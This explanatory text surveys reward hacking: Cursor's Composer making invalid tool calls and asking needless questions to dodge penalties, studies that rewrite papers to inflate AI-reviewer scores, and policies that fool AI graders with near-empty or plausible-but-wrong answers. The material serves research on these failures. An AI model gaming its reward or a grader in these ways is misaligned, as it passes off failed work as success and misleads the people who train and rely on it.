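Programmers judge a model's output much more often than chatbot users do. Cursor's editor has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next change, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe training it on whether programmers accepted its suggestions, releasing a new version and collecting fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours.

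They wanted the model to show a suggestion only if it had at least a 25% chance of acceptance, because unwanted suggestions are distracting. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Let p be the probability that the user accepts a suggestion. The expected reward for showing it is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward shows the suggestion above that threshold and nothing below it. The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

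The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Cursor's chart is labelled as a percentage improvement, so the 28% is probably a relative rise. The number of accepted suggestions would then have stayed about level, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to about 487. The simplified reward would roughly double in total, from 50 to 106, although users would accept only about three more suggestions.

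Cursor wanted fewer interruptions, so this isn't reward hacking. But a higher acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the model made better suggestions, fewer suggestions, or both. The data also don't include programmers' judgements of the suggestions that the model withheld. The model withholds a valuable suggestion with a 20% chance of acceptance along with the bad ones, and programmers can't object because they never see it.

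### How Composer escaped negative labels

Cursor also makes Composer, a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code on a user's instructions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training the agent on users' responses and producing a new version as often as every five hours. Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work.

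One case involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to ask another program to do something, such as open a file. The team had been discarding any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those examples were discarded and never earned a negative reward.

A broken call can earn more than an honest attempt. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1. On a task where Composer succeeds 20% of the time, an honest attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Training makes the failed attempts less probable, and because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one, broken calls become more probable even though nothing rewards them directly. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. A broken call would then earn −1 in this example, so even an attempt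 that will probably fail would be the better choice.

Composer also learned to avoid penalties by asking the user clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. This was harder to recognise because Cursor wanted Composer to ask questions when instructions were ambiguous. But the reward did not penalise Composer however many questions it asked, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. The team noticed this while monitoring Composer and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of editing, though they do not say how.

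When an attempt would probably score below zero, Composer could get zero by asking a question, just as Tab could by making no suggestion. This does little harm in Tab, because the programmer can simply keep typing, but a user who asks Composer to fix a bug still has the bug if it only asks a question.

The same escape can arise wherever some outputs never get a label. A company that trains only on replies with a thumbs up or down has no record of the replies nobody rated, so a model could reduce its thumbs-down count by giving answers too bland to annoy anyone. Counting every missing label as a failure closes this gap but can create another bias. When Han and colleagues counted every reply without a heart as a 0, proper refusals became negative examples. Tracking how often outputs go without a verdict also helps, as Cursor's team did in effect by watching the rate of editing.

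The behaviour a label encourages depends on what the label leaves out. Composer asked more questions because asking one avoided the penalty for a bad edit, while Meta's chatbot asked fewer because users tended to give hearts to replies that ended the conversation. A general rule to reward or penalise questions would have fixed one product and made the other worse.

### Do real users expose cheating?

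Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on live users, because the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects and scores their reactions. But they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users need their work done and are less forgiving. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition, and each attempted hack becomes in effect a bug report.

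The argument depends on that condition, and both of Composer's hacks happened because it was not met. The users were real, but the reward did not reflect the missing work. In the case of the questions, live use revealed the hack only because the team was watching the rate of editing, which was separate from the reward.

Meta's experience fits the argument less well. Its users gave more hearts to the version with the lower helpfulness score, and researchers found the goodbyes by reading replies and counting words. Each user saw only one version, so few could have known that another would have helped them more.

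OpenAI's case partly supports the argument. Real users exposed the sycophancy within two days of the full release, but they did so through public complaints, after the recorded reactions of trial users had favoured the update. Perhaps flattery becomes irritating only after several days, or perhaps a small trial includes too few people who complain loudly. The complaints also exposed only the worst version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the same of "the last couple of" updates, but OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones.

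People can penalise a harm only once they notice it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines this by using AI models to classify conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The share was lower where users had actually acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. But most users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed still held those beliefs, so they had no reason to report a fault.

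Cursor's users can judge its output better than most users can judge other products, because code often fails visibly and soon. Its team also measures what users do after they first see an edit. In a live test, one version of Composer raised the share of edits that stayed in the user's code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. An edit that stays in the code is better evidence of quality than a click, but counting dissatisfied messages misses users who give up on the agent. Programmers also miss faults. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, raters who could run the code still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs.

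At the time of the post, Composer usually got feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work unattended for longer and users to judge the finished result, which would make feedback rarer but clearer. An agent would then find it harder to avoid a verdict by asking questions. But each verdict would cover hours of work, most of which the user hadn't watched, so there would be more faults that the user could accept without noticing.

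## Rewriting papers to satisfy AI reviewers

An author who wants to satisfy an AI reviewer can rewrite the paper. This requires no users and no model training, whereas Cursor needed a constant supply of users' reactions to retrain its models.

Usually, a language model rewrites parts of the paper using the repeated search described earlier, starting each round from the version that the AI reviewer scored highest. The model often sees the whole review, so it can respond to particular complaints. In principle, it changes only the presentation and not the experiments, data or results. Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. Most conferences forbid this, but visible rewriting looks like ordinary editing.

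A small gain in score can be enough to get a borderline paper accepted. On the ten-point scale that ICLR has used, a 5 means marginally below the acceptance threshold and a 6 means marginally above it. Suppose an AI reviewer's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and it accepts papers that score at least 6. A randomly chosen paper then has a 16% chance of acceptance. Adding 0.45 points, the average gain in one of the studies below, raises the chance to 29%. Adding 1.21 points, the average gain in another, raises it to 58%. A conference with a fixed number of places would have to raise its threshold in response, which would hurt authors who had not rewritten their papers.

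### Six studies from 2026

Two of the studies changed only the abstract. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had a language model write eight paraphrases in each of 32 rounds, guided by the scores of the previous eight. This took about 2,000 reviews per paper. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, usually tried only 20 versions of each abstract, which took about five minutes and cost about one dollar per paper.

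The other four studies rewrote whole papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gave a model the paper and one AI review and had it rewrite the paper once, for about $0.25. It calls this "paper laundering". *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) ran ten rounds of rewriting on submissions to ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system shared by computational linguistics conferences. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) ran up to eight rounds with a system that chose from more than 20 rewriting strategies in response to the reviews.

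In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) mostly changed one rhetorical feature at a time, such as how boldly a paper claims to be new, instead of using a search. They varied each feature in both directions. Including the 120 originals and some combined and repeated rewrites, this produced 4,200 manuscripts.

| Study | Papers | AI reviewers | What the rewriter could change | Main result |
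|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaneko (January) | 128 for each of five conferences, none accepted there | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 | Abstract | With ICLR's instructions, average score rose from 4.2 to between 5.2 and 6.4 |
| Baumann and colleagues (May) | 60 from ICLR 2026 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Whole text, once | Average gain of 0.45 out of 10 |
| Hatzel and colleagues (May) | 984, about a third rejected | Qwen3.6-35B | Whole text, under three sets of rules | Higher scores for 36% of papers |
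| Li, Zhang and colleagues (June) | 80 rejected conference papers, 20 journal papers | GPT 5.4 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash | Abstract | Significant gain for about 38% of the rejected papers |
| Yang and colleagues (June) | Over 500 preprints | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, GPT-5-mini | Text, but no data, equations or results | 75.1% gained at least one point; average gain of 1.21 out of 10 |
| Li, Wang and colleagues (August) | 120 from ICLR 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 | Whole text, usually one feature at a time | Average changes between −0.35 and +0.29 |

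These results aren't directly comparable, because Baumann and colleagues average over all their papers, while Li, Zhang and colleagues include only the papers where the rewriting worked. For those papers, they report gains of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini.

Yang and colleagues compared several methods more directly by running them on the same subset of papers. A single rewrite like the one Baumann and colleagues used gained 0.33 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.25 with Sonnet 4.5. A much shorter version of Kaneko's abstract search gained 0.46 and 0.27. Yang and colleagues' own system gained 1.53 and 1.02, so both repeated feedback and access to the rest of the text seem to matter.

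A search that keeps the highest-scoring version of a paper tends to favor versions that scored well by luck. To address this, Li, Zhang and colleagues collected eight reviews of each paper before and after rewriting. They report that more than 60% of papers scored higher with the best of three rewriting strategies. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because the best of three versions would beat the original up to 75% of the time even if rewriting had no effect. The 38% of papers with a statistically significant gain are much better evidence, because three tests with a 5% false-positive rate would show a gain by chance in at most 15% of papers.

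Luck matters less in Yang and colleagues' results. Their AI reviewers gave nearly the same score each time they reviewed the same paper (standard deviation of 0.28 points or less), so luck in picking the best of eight versions, each reviewed three times, would account for only about 0.2 points of the average gain of 1.21.

### Did the science stay the same?

A higher score is evidence of gaming only if the paper's substance hasn't improved, and the studies controlled this with varying success.

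Kaneko's limits were among the tightest. A program discarded any paraphrase that scored below 0.85 for similarity to the original, or that a language model rated much less natural than the original. Three doctoral students then rated how closely 64 of the paraphrased abstracts matched the originals in meaning, on a scale where 2 meant identical. Their average ratings were 1.7, 1.7 and 1.8, about the same as for unoptimised paraphrases.

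Li, Zhang and colleagues tried three strategies. One was to paraphrase the abstract while keeping its meaning, with the same model writing and checking the paraphrases. Another was to write a new abstract from a summary of the paper. The instructions for the third, which they call "overclaiming", were milder than the name suggests. The researchers asked the model to strengthen the framing and cut needless hedging, but also to avoid exaggeration and keep claims in proportion to the evidence.

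Baumann and colleagues describe their rewrites as cosmetic, but at least one of their prompts told the model to address every weakness in the review, add missing comparisons and related work, and aim for a score of 10. The model had no new experiments to report, and Baumann and colleagues found that the larger edits were mostly invented interpretations that the results did not support. Their average gain of 0.45 therefore comes from changes to both style and content, and some of the content changes made the papers less accurate.

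Hatzel and colleagues made the same criticism and designed their three sets of rules in response. The strictest allowed only cosmetic edits. The middle one used a version of Baumann and colleagues' prompt without the instructions that invited larger changes. The loosest let the model do anything to get the paper accepted, including inventing results. A second call to the model checked that each edit was of a permitted type, but this check was not independent, because the same model was also the reviewer and rewriter.

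*Review Arcade* concludes that gaming works "in specific scenarios". In a comment on an earlier version, which gave a figure of up to 35% of papers, the team says the gains came without meaningful changes to the papers.

Yang and colleagues let the system rewrite each paper's abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion freely, but only rephrase the methods and analysis. It could not change the data, figures, equations, proofs or numerical results. Three people compared 30 pairs of versions without knowing which was the original. They rated how well each rewrite preserved the original, giving the experimental setup 1.93 out of 2 and the main claims and conclusions 0.97. By the study's standard, 20 of the 30 pairs kept their meaning.

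Yang and colleagues take this as support for their view that the science did not change. But a paper's main claims are part of its science, and a reviewer has good reason to respond when those claims change. One of Yang and colleagues' examples also undermines their view. The AI reviewer complained that a paper lacked an analysis of computational complexity, and the complaint disappeared after the system added one to the discussion. If the analysis was correct, the rewrite fixed a real gap in the paper.

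Li, Wang and colleagues asked their rewriting models to preserve methods, reported values and scientific meaning. The study's automatic checks covered only fixed elements such as citations, equations, code and links to figures. The models could still reword captions and rearrange tables, so this study also relies on them to follow the instructions.

### Which changes worked

Changing how a paper presents its importance worked better than polishing its prose. The table shows Li, Wang and colleagues' results, averaged across all reviewers, rewriting models and instructions.

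| Feature | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Boldness about claims and novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the stated scope | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complex words and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

For novelty and scope, cautious wording lowered scores more than bold wording raised them. An author who limits a claim to the settings tested therefore loses points, even though the limited claim informs readers better. Across all conditions, emphasising the evidence instead of playing it down changed the chance of at least a weak accept by 13 percentage points on average.

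Rewriting tended to raise the scores of low-scoring papers and lower those of high-scoring papers, whichever way the feature moved. Chance alone produces some of this, because a paper with an unluckily low first score will usually do better next time. Li, Zhang and colleagues similarly found significant gains for over 50% of the papers the AI reviewer had clearly rejected, compared with under 30% of borderline ones. Chance may explain some of that difference too. Comparing two opposite rewrites of the same paper largely avoids the problem, since both start from the same original score.

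In Yang and colleagues' study, an improved list of contributions appeared in 87% of the first rounds that succeeded. In later rounds, other changes did better. The system kept the new version 49% of the time when it repositioned a paper against related work and 45% of the time when it expanded the discussion, compared with an average of 31% over all rounds. For rounds that included local polishing, the figure was 28%. The system often combined strategies and chose them to suit the reviews, so these figures don't isolate the effect of each strategy.

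One paper in the study proposed a new measure of how well a method simplifies complex data, and tested it on two datasets. The AI reviewer gave it 3 out of 10, partly because it considered two datasets too few for a leading conference. The system added no data but described the two datasets as "complementary data regimes". The next review repeated this phrase as a strength and raised the score to 6, though it still mildly criticized the use of only two datasets.

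Rewriting a paper increased the AI reviewers' praise more reliably than it reduced their criticism. Their reviews became more positive about the paper's strengths in 86% of rounds, but also more critical of its weaknesses in 32%. Criticism became harsher in about one in six of the rounds where the score rose. Scores levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5 for papers with concrete gaps in their experiments, so missing evidence still had some effect on the reviews.

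Li, Zhang and colleagues got the best results by writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, especially with GPT 5.4 Mini. Overclaiming, by making the existing abstract more assertive, worked less often, but the gains were of similar size when it did work.

The studies seem to disagree about whether a reviewer's feedback helps. Kaneko found that generating the same number of paraphrases without feedback raised the average ICLR score only from 4.2 to 4.6. But Li, Wang and colleagues found that a second rewrite guided by an AI review did not consistently beat one done without a review, and that further rewrites helped less and less.

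This is likely because the searches discarded versions that failed. Kaneko kept the best version from all 32 rounds, and Yang and colleagues' system returned to the previous version whenever a change did not help. Li, Wang and colleagues always rewrote the latest version. Reviews may be more useful for choosing between versions than for guiding rewrites. A comparison by Yang and colleagues partly fits this. With Claude Sonnet 4, their full system gained 1.53 points, while a system with the same number of rounds and reviews, but a fixed set of strategies and no rule for rejecting bad versions, gained 0.90.

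### Moving from one AI reviewer to another

Authors usually don't know which model will review their paper, so gaming the review is practical only if the gains carry over to other models. Yang and colleagues found that they do, though with some loss: papers gained 1.42 points on average with the model they had been optimised for and 0.88 with a different one.

| Model used during rewriting | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gain with GPT-5-mini |
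|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | **+2.27** | +1.07 | +0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.93 | **+1.20** | +0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.93 | +0.13 | **+0.80** |

Papers optimised for Sonnet 4.5 gained more when reviewed by Sonnet 4 than by Sonnet 4.5. How easily a reviewer can be swayed may therefore matter as much as whether the paper was optimised for that reviewer. The smallest gain, 0.13, came from papers optimised for GPT-5-mini and reviewed by Sonnet 4.5.

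Kaneko also found that the gains partly transferred to other reviewers. Averaged over the five conferences' different scales, scores rose from 2.7 to between 4.2 and 4.5 with the original reviewer, and to between 3.2 and 3.8 with others. The gain with other reviewers was roughly a third to three fifths of the gain with the original. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' tests, rewriting succeeded less often with a new reviewer, but successful papers gained about as much.

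AI reviewers may also favour text written by a similar model. Baumann and colleagues suggest this because GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. But they used only GPT models to rewrite the papers, so Claude may raise its scores less whichever model does the rewriting. Kaneko tested several rewriting models and found that each reviewer raised its scores more for papers rewritten by the same model, though the difference was slight for Gemini 2.5.

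Baumann and colleagues argue that transfer makes AI reviewers riskier than inconsistent human ones. Human reviewers' weaknesses vary from person to person, so some of their errors cancel when a conference combines their opinions. In their sample, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Averaging would not remove a bias that several AI reviewers share. However, Baumann and colleagues did not test whether the rewritten papers would also sway human reviewers.

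### What stricter instructions changed

Telling an AI reviewer to be strict lowers its scores but doesn't make it harder to game. Li, Wang and colleagues had every version reviewed under both standard and strict instructions. The strict instructions lowered the overall score by 1.36 points on average, but stronger versions still gained an average of 0.18 points over the original, compared with 0.14 under standard instructions. The gain from emphasising favourable evidence rose from 0.20 under standard instructions to 0.38 under strict ones.

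With a fixed threshold, a stricter reviewer would accept fewer papers, including fewer rewritten ones. But a conference with a fixed number of places has to rank papers. Subtracting the same 1.36 points from every score doesn't change the ranking, so a rewritten paper keeps its advantage.

Telling an AI reviewer to be strict doesn't always make its scores strict. Baumann and colleagues told their AI reviewers to keep "incredibly high standards" and make sure that only the best papers got in. The GPT reviewer still averaged 7.3 out of 10 and the Claude reviewer 6.1, while the human reviewers averaged 4.3. A score of 6 means marginally above the threshold, so a conference using the GPT scores would need a much higher cut-off. Rewriting would then help papers just below that cut-off the most.

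Rewrites tuned to one set of reviewing instructions also raised scores under others. Yang and colleagues optimised papers under ICLR's guidelines, then had Sonnet 4.5 review them under the guidelines of NeurIPS and ICML, another large machine-learning conference. Scores rose by 0.60 points under NeurIPS's guidelines and 0.53 under ICML's, both on six-point scales.

Hatzel and colleagues tried five sets of instructions on six models, from a bare request for a review to a detailed prompt that told the model to act as a senior expert. Agreement with human reviewers varied considerably with the instructions. When results were averaged over all five sets, no model came closer to the human scores than a constant guess of 2.5 out of 5. With its best instructions, GPT-OSS-120B had an average error of 0.65 points, slightly better than the constant guess's 0.68. An author who raises a paper's score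 from one of these models has therefore learned little about whether human reviewers would like the paper more.

### Does clearer writing deserve a better score?

Some of these papers may simply be better written, in which case the higher score corrects an earlier mistake. ICLR asks reviewers to rate presentation, and a clear abstract can help a reader see a contribution that a confusing one hid.

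Baumann and colleagues reply that laundering involves no new experiments, serves the AI reviewer's preferences and makes papers more alike. In their sample, the average similarity between papers, measured on their abstracts and introductions, rose by 6.5%. These are reasonable concerns about the effect on scientific writing, but they don't answer the objection, because a paper can become clearer without new experiments and clear papers may resemble each other.

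Li, Zhang and colleagues offer more direct evidence. Ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than ratings for presentation, although better writing should mainly affect presentation. The most effective rewrites were also slightly less fluent than the originals, as measured by how easily GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, could predict the text. But a precise technical sentence can be hard for that model to predict and still be clear to an expert. The prompt for those rewrites also asked for more clarity and precision, so some of the abstracts may really have improved. The rewrites that kept the original meaning are a better test, and they also raised scores.

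The opposed rewrites give the clearest sign that readability is not the main cause of the higher scores. Simpler words and sentences raised scores by only 0.01 points and plainer technical language by 0.03, when both should have helped more if AI reviewers were rewarding clarity. Emphasising favourable comparisons made a much larger difference, even though the rewriting models were told not to change the reported numbers. But a reader might fairly reward a paper for pointing out a comparison that was easy to miss.

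Comparing a paper's scores before and after one rewrite doesn't show whether the rewrite made the paper clearer or gamed the AI reviewer. A control group of ordinary paraphrases shows how much of the gain comes from editing in general. In Kaneko's ICLR results, ordinary paraphrasing accounted for 0.4 points of a total gain of between 1.0 and 2.2. Rewriting the same paper in opposite directions helps to identify which feature the reviewer rewards, but neither method shows whether the higher score is deserved.

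Answering that question requires people who can judge the science. Li, Zhang and colleagues define a legitimate test of gaming as one in which expert reviewers would value both versions about equally. They assume their test meets this definition because only the abstract changes, but they did not ask experts to score the two versions. The people who checked the rewrites by Kaneko and by Yang and colleagues judged whether the meaning had changed, but not which version was the better paper.

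Researchers could test this directly by giving each version to different experts, without telling them about the rewriting, and comparing their scores with the AI reviewer's. If the experts' scores rose as much as the AI reviewer's, clearer writing would be a good explanation. If only the AI reviewer's score rose, the rewrite would have exploited a weakness in the AI reviewer. The experts could also answer factual questions about the paper, which would show whether the new version was easier to understand or just more impressive.

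Even that test has a limit, because rhetoric may sway experts too. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* measures how boldly authors write by having language models with different personas write up the same content. An AI judge compares the versions in pairs, and a statistical model turns its choices into a single scale. Across 8,485 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, visionary framing predicted more citations and media attention, even after controlling for peer reviewers' evaluations. Readers may be responding to the framing, or people with ambitious ideas may also describe them more ambitiously. The study also found that rhetorical strength rose sharply after 2023.

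### Effects on human editors

An inflated AI review can change a conference's decision only if the people making it give the review weight. If an area chair averaged three human scores with one AI score, a gain of 1.21 points from the AI reviewer would raise the average by about 0.3. That could matter for a borderline paper, though area chairs also read the reviews and need not follow the average.

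Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that inflated reviews could lead some area chairs to recommend acceptance instead of rejection. They point out that repeated AI reviews often agree more closely after the abstract is rewritten. In their illustration, eight scores between 3 and 5 become seven 5s and a 6, which an editor might read as a confident verdict. Their concern is plausible, but they report no experiment with human editors.

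The available evidence on people is indirect. At ICLR 2025, 27% of reviewers who received AI feedback revised their reviews. The feedback was about their reviews, so this shows that AI comments can influence reviewers, but not that a higher AI score can change a decision. Baumann and colleagues also cite a survey from AAAI 2026, a large AI conference that supplied AI reviews alongside human ones. Participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors. People who trust a review are presumably more likely to act on it.

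*The AI Review Lottery* (2025), which Baumann and colleagues also cite, links AI-assisted reviews to higher scores and acceptance rates. This is closer to the question, but it concerns generous reviews in general, not reviews that an author has deliberately inflated.

Baumann and colleagues' data from ICLR 2026 suggest that decisions follow human reviews more closely than AI-generated ones. They used labels from an AI-text detector to find 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind. When an accepted paper was compared with a rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. The AI scores may have had some influence on the decisions, or may have reflected qualities that area chairs noticed for themselves.

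NeurIPS 2026 is running a randomised experiment in which reviewers work without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing how each was produced. The experiment should show how AI help affects review quality, but it does not test papers rewritten to satisfy AI reviewers. A conference could measure the effect of such rewriting by randomly showing area chairs an AI review of either the original or the rewritten version of a paper, keeping everything else the same, and comparing their recommendations.

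## Training models against AI graders

An author rewriting a paper may ask an AI reviewer for a few thousand verdicts, and this changes only that paper. Training a model against an AI grader takes many more verdicts and can change everything the model writes afterwards.

Developers use AI graders mainly because people are slow and expensive. One of the short training runs below needed 76,800 verdicts. A person spending one minute on each would need 1,280 hours, or more than seven months of full-time work. An AI grader can also judge tasks that no program can check. But in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), graders that reasoned before giving a score took up 32 processors for about five days, as many processors as the model being trained.

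A developer usually keeps the same AI grader for a whole training run, so the policy can learn to exploit the grader's repeated mistakes. Researchers can count those mistakes on tasks with a right answer, but on more subjective tasks they often have to rely on another AI model to identify them.

### Near-empty answers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a grading error they discovered when a training run collapsed. Their grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received a question, the correct answer and the policy's response, and output yes or no. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, containing only opening phrases that introduced a solution without giving one, and the grader kept accepting them.

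Zhao and colleagues then tried ten near-empty responses, including single punctuation marks and a blank space, on questions from five collections. All the questions had reference answers, and most were mathematical. The table shows how often different graders accepted these responses. The worst case is the highest acceptance rate for any one response on any one collection.

| Grader | Accepted on average | Worst case |
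|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Repaired 7B grader | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B had seemed reliable because its agreement with people on ordinary answers was 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That test could not reveal the problem with single-colon answers, because ordinary answers rarely take that form. The good results for Meta's predictor of heart reactions had the same limitation, because they came from replies that nobody had optimised against it.

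To repair the grader, Zhao and colleagues had a model answer 20,000 of the training questions, kept only the first sentence of each answer, and labelled it "no". They added these examples to 160,000 ordinary ones and trained two new graders on the mixture. The smaller one still agreed with people at 0.90 and rejected nearly all of the near-empty responses, none of which had appeared in its training data. But the test used a fixed list of responses, and a policy trained against the repaired grader might find a different weakness.

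Asking graders to reason first and taking a majority vote of five judgements did not reliably reduce false acceptances. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### Which mistakes a policy finds

A policy can exploit a grader's mistake only if it sometimes produces the output that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, use this to predict which mistake a policy will exploit first. If the policy produces N answers per training step, a fraction p of them follow some empty pattern, and the grader accepts that pattern with probability F, then

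rewarded uses per step = N × p × F.

A pattern's exposure is the average number of rewards it earns per training step. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that appears in 0.5% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time earns about 1.2. The first pattern should therefore spread sooner, even though the grader rejects it more often.

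Lyu and colleagues trained a policy on mathematics problems, with the grader's yes-or-no verdict as the only reward. Before this, they trained the policy to produce 14 empty patterns at different rates. The policy exploited the grader in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure spread first. Predictions based on the grader's acceptance rate alone would have been right in only six of those runs. To check their automatic test of correctness, they marked 200 responses by hand without seeing its results, and agreed with it on 195.

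The policy exploited the grader in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems with planted patterns, and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems. This fits the earlier calculation that GRPO reinforces an accepted answer most strongly when few others in its group are accepted.

The first pattern to spread did not always last. Once it made up most of a group, its reward was no longer above the group's average, and a pattern that the grader accepted more often could replace it. In at least three of four runs where a rule rejected one pattern, the policy still exploited another.

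These experiments made the patterns much more common than they would naturally be. Before the special training, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 answers followed any of the 14 patterns, and runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training involved over five million answers. At the same natural rate, a run of that size would contain about 580 empty answers, which a small test would probably miss.

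### Wrong answers that look right

Blocking empty answers does not stop a policy from writing complete but wrong solutions. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics. The graders saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer, and the reward depended on how strongly they favoured "yes" over "no". The table compares results on 200 separate problems before training and after 150 steps.

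| Grader's size (parameters) | 0.5B policy: accepted | 0.5B policy: correct | 1.5B policy: accepted | 1.5B policy: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

With the smallest grader and the smaller policy, the hacked share reached about 91%. The largest grader limited the damage but still made mistakes. It accepted one solution that correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added these up to 31 instead of 41.

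Wang also trained both policies on the correct answers. The larger one improved by 5.4 percentage points, so its lack of progress under the graders came from their verdicts. The smaller one showed no clear gain even with correct answers, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the graders, though they may still have caused its fall to 9%.

Adding more graders may not help if they make the same mistakes. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model judge its own answers to school mathematics problems and then trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share of its own answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Graders from two other model families also accepted more of its wrong answers after training. When an answer passed only if all three graders on a panel accepted it, 44% of the wrong answers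 passed before training and 55% afterwards.

The ratio T/F from the selection formula fell from about 1.5 to 1.07 for the model's own verdicts, so choosing outputs by those verdicts would then have barely improved the share of correct ones.

Zhou kept accuracy low by preventing the model from writing out its reasoning. When the model could write out its reasoning, its accuracy was about 84%. This left fewer mistakes for the grader to accept, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was only about 9 points.

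A grader told to recompute the solution still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but this fell to 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's. Such a grader accepts a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake. The method works only if the grader can solve the problem and compare answers exactly, so it would not work for judging an essay.

Larger models show the same pattern. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as grader. The reward was the share of eight yes-or-no votes in the policy's favour. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising.

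Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to also act as a critic that argued against each solution before the grader voted. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when they trained on the correct answers, and accuracy stayed high for longer. But in early runs the critic also exploited the grader, writing longer and longer criticisms and winning on almost every problem, so the researchers capped its criticisms at 150 words.

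### Open-ended tasks

When a task has no answer key, a grader may prefer a certain style without anyone being able to show that a particular verdict is wrong. Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to exploit such preferences by writing a preamble, or set of instructions, for a second model that answered the user's question. A grader scored the answer from 1 to 10, and training changed only the small model. The test questions ranged from creative writing and role-play, which are largely subjective, to mathematics and coding.

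The preambles raised the average scores of three answering models by 0.64, 0.35 and 0.16 points. Alazraki and colleagues also had other graders and human experts rate the answers from the model with the largest gain.

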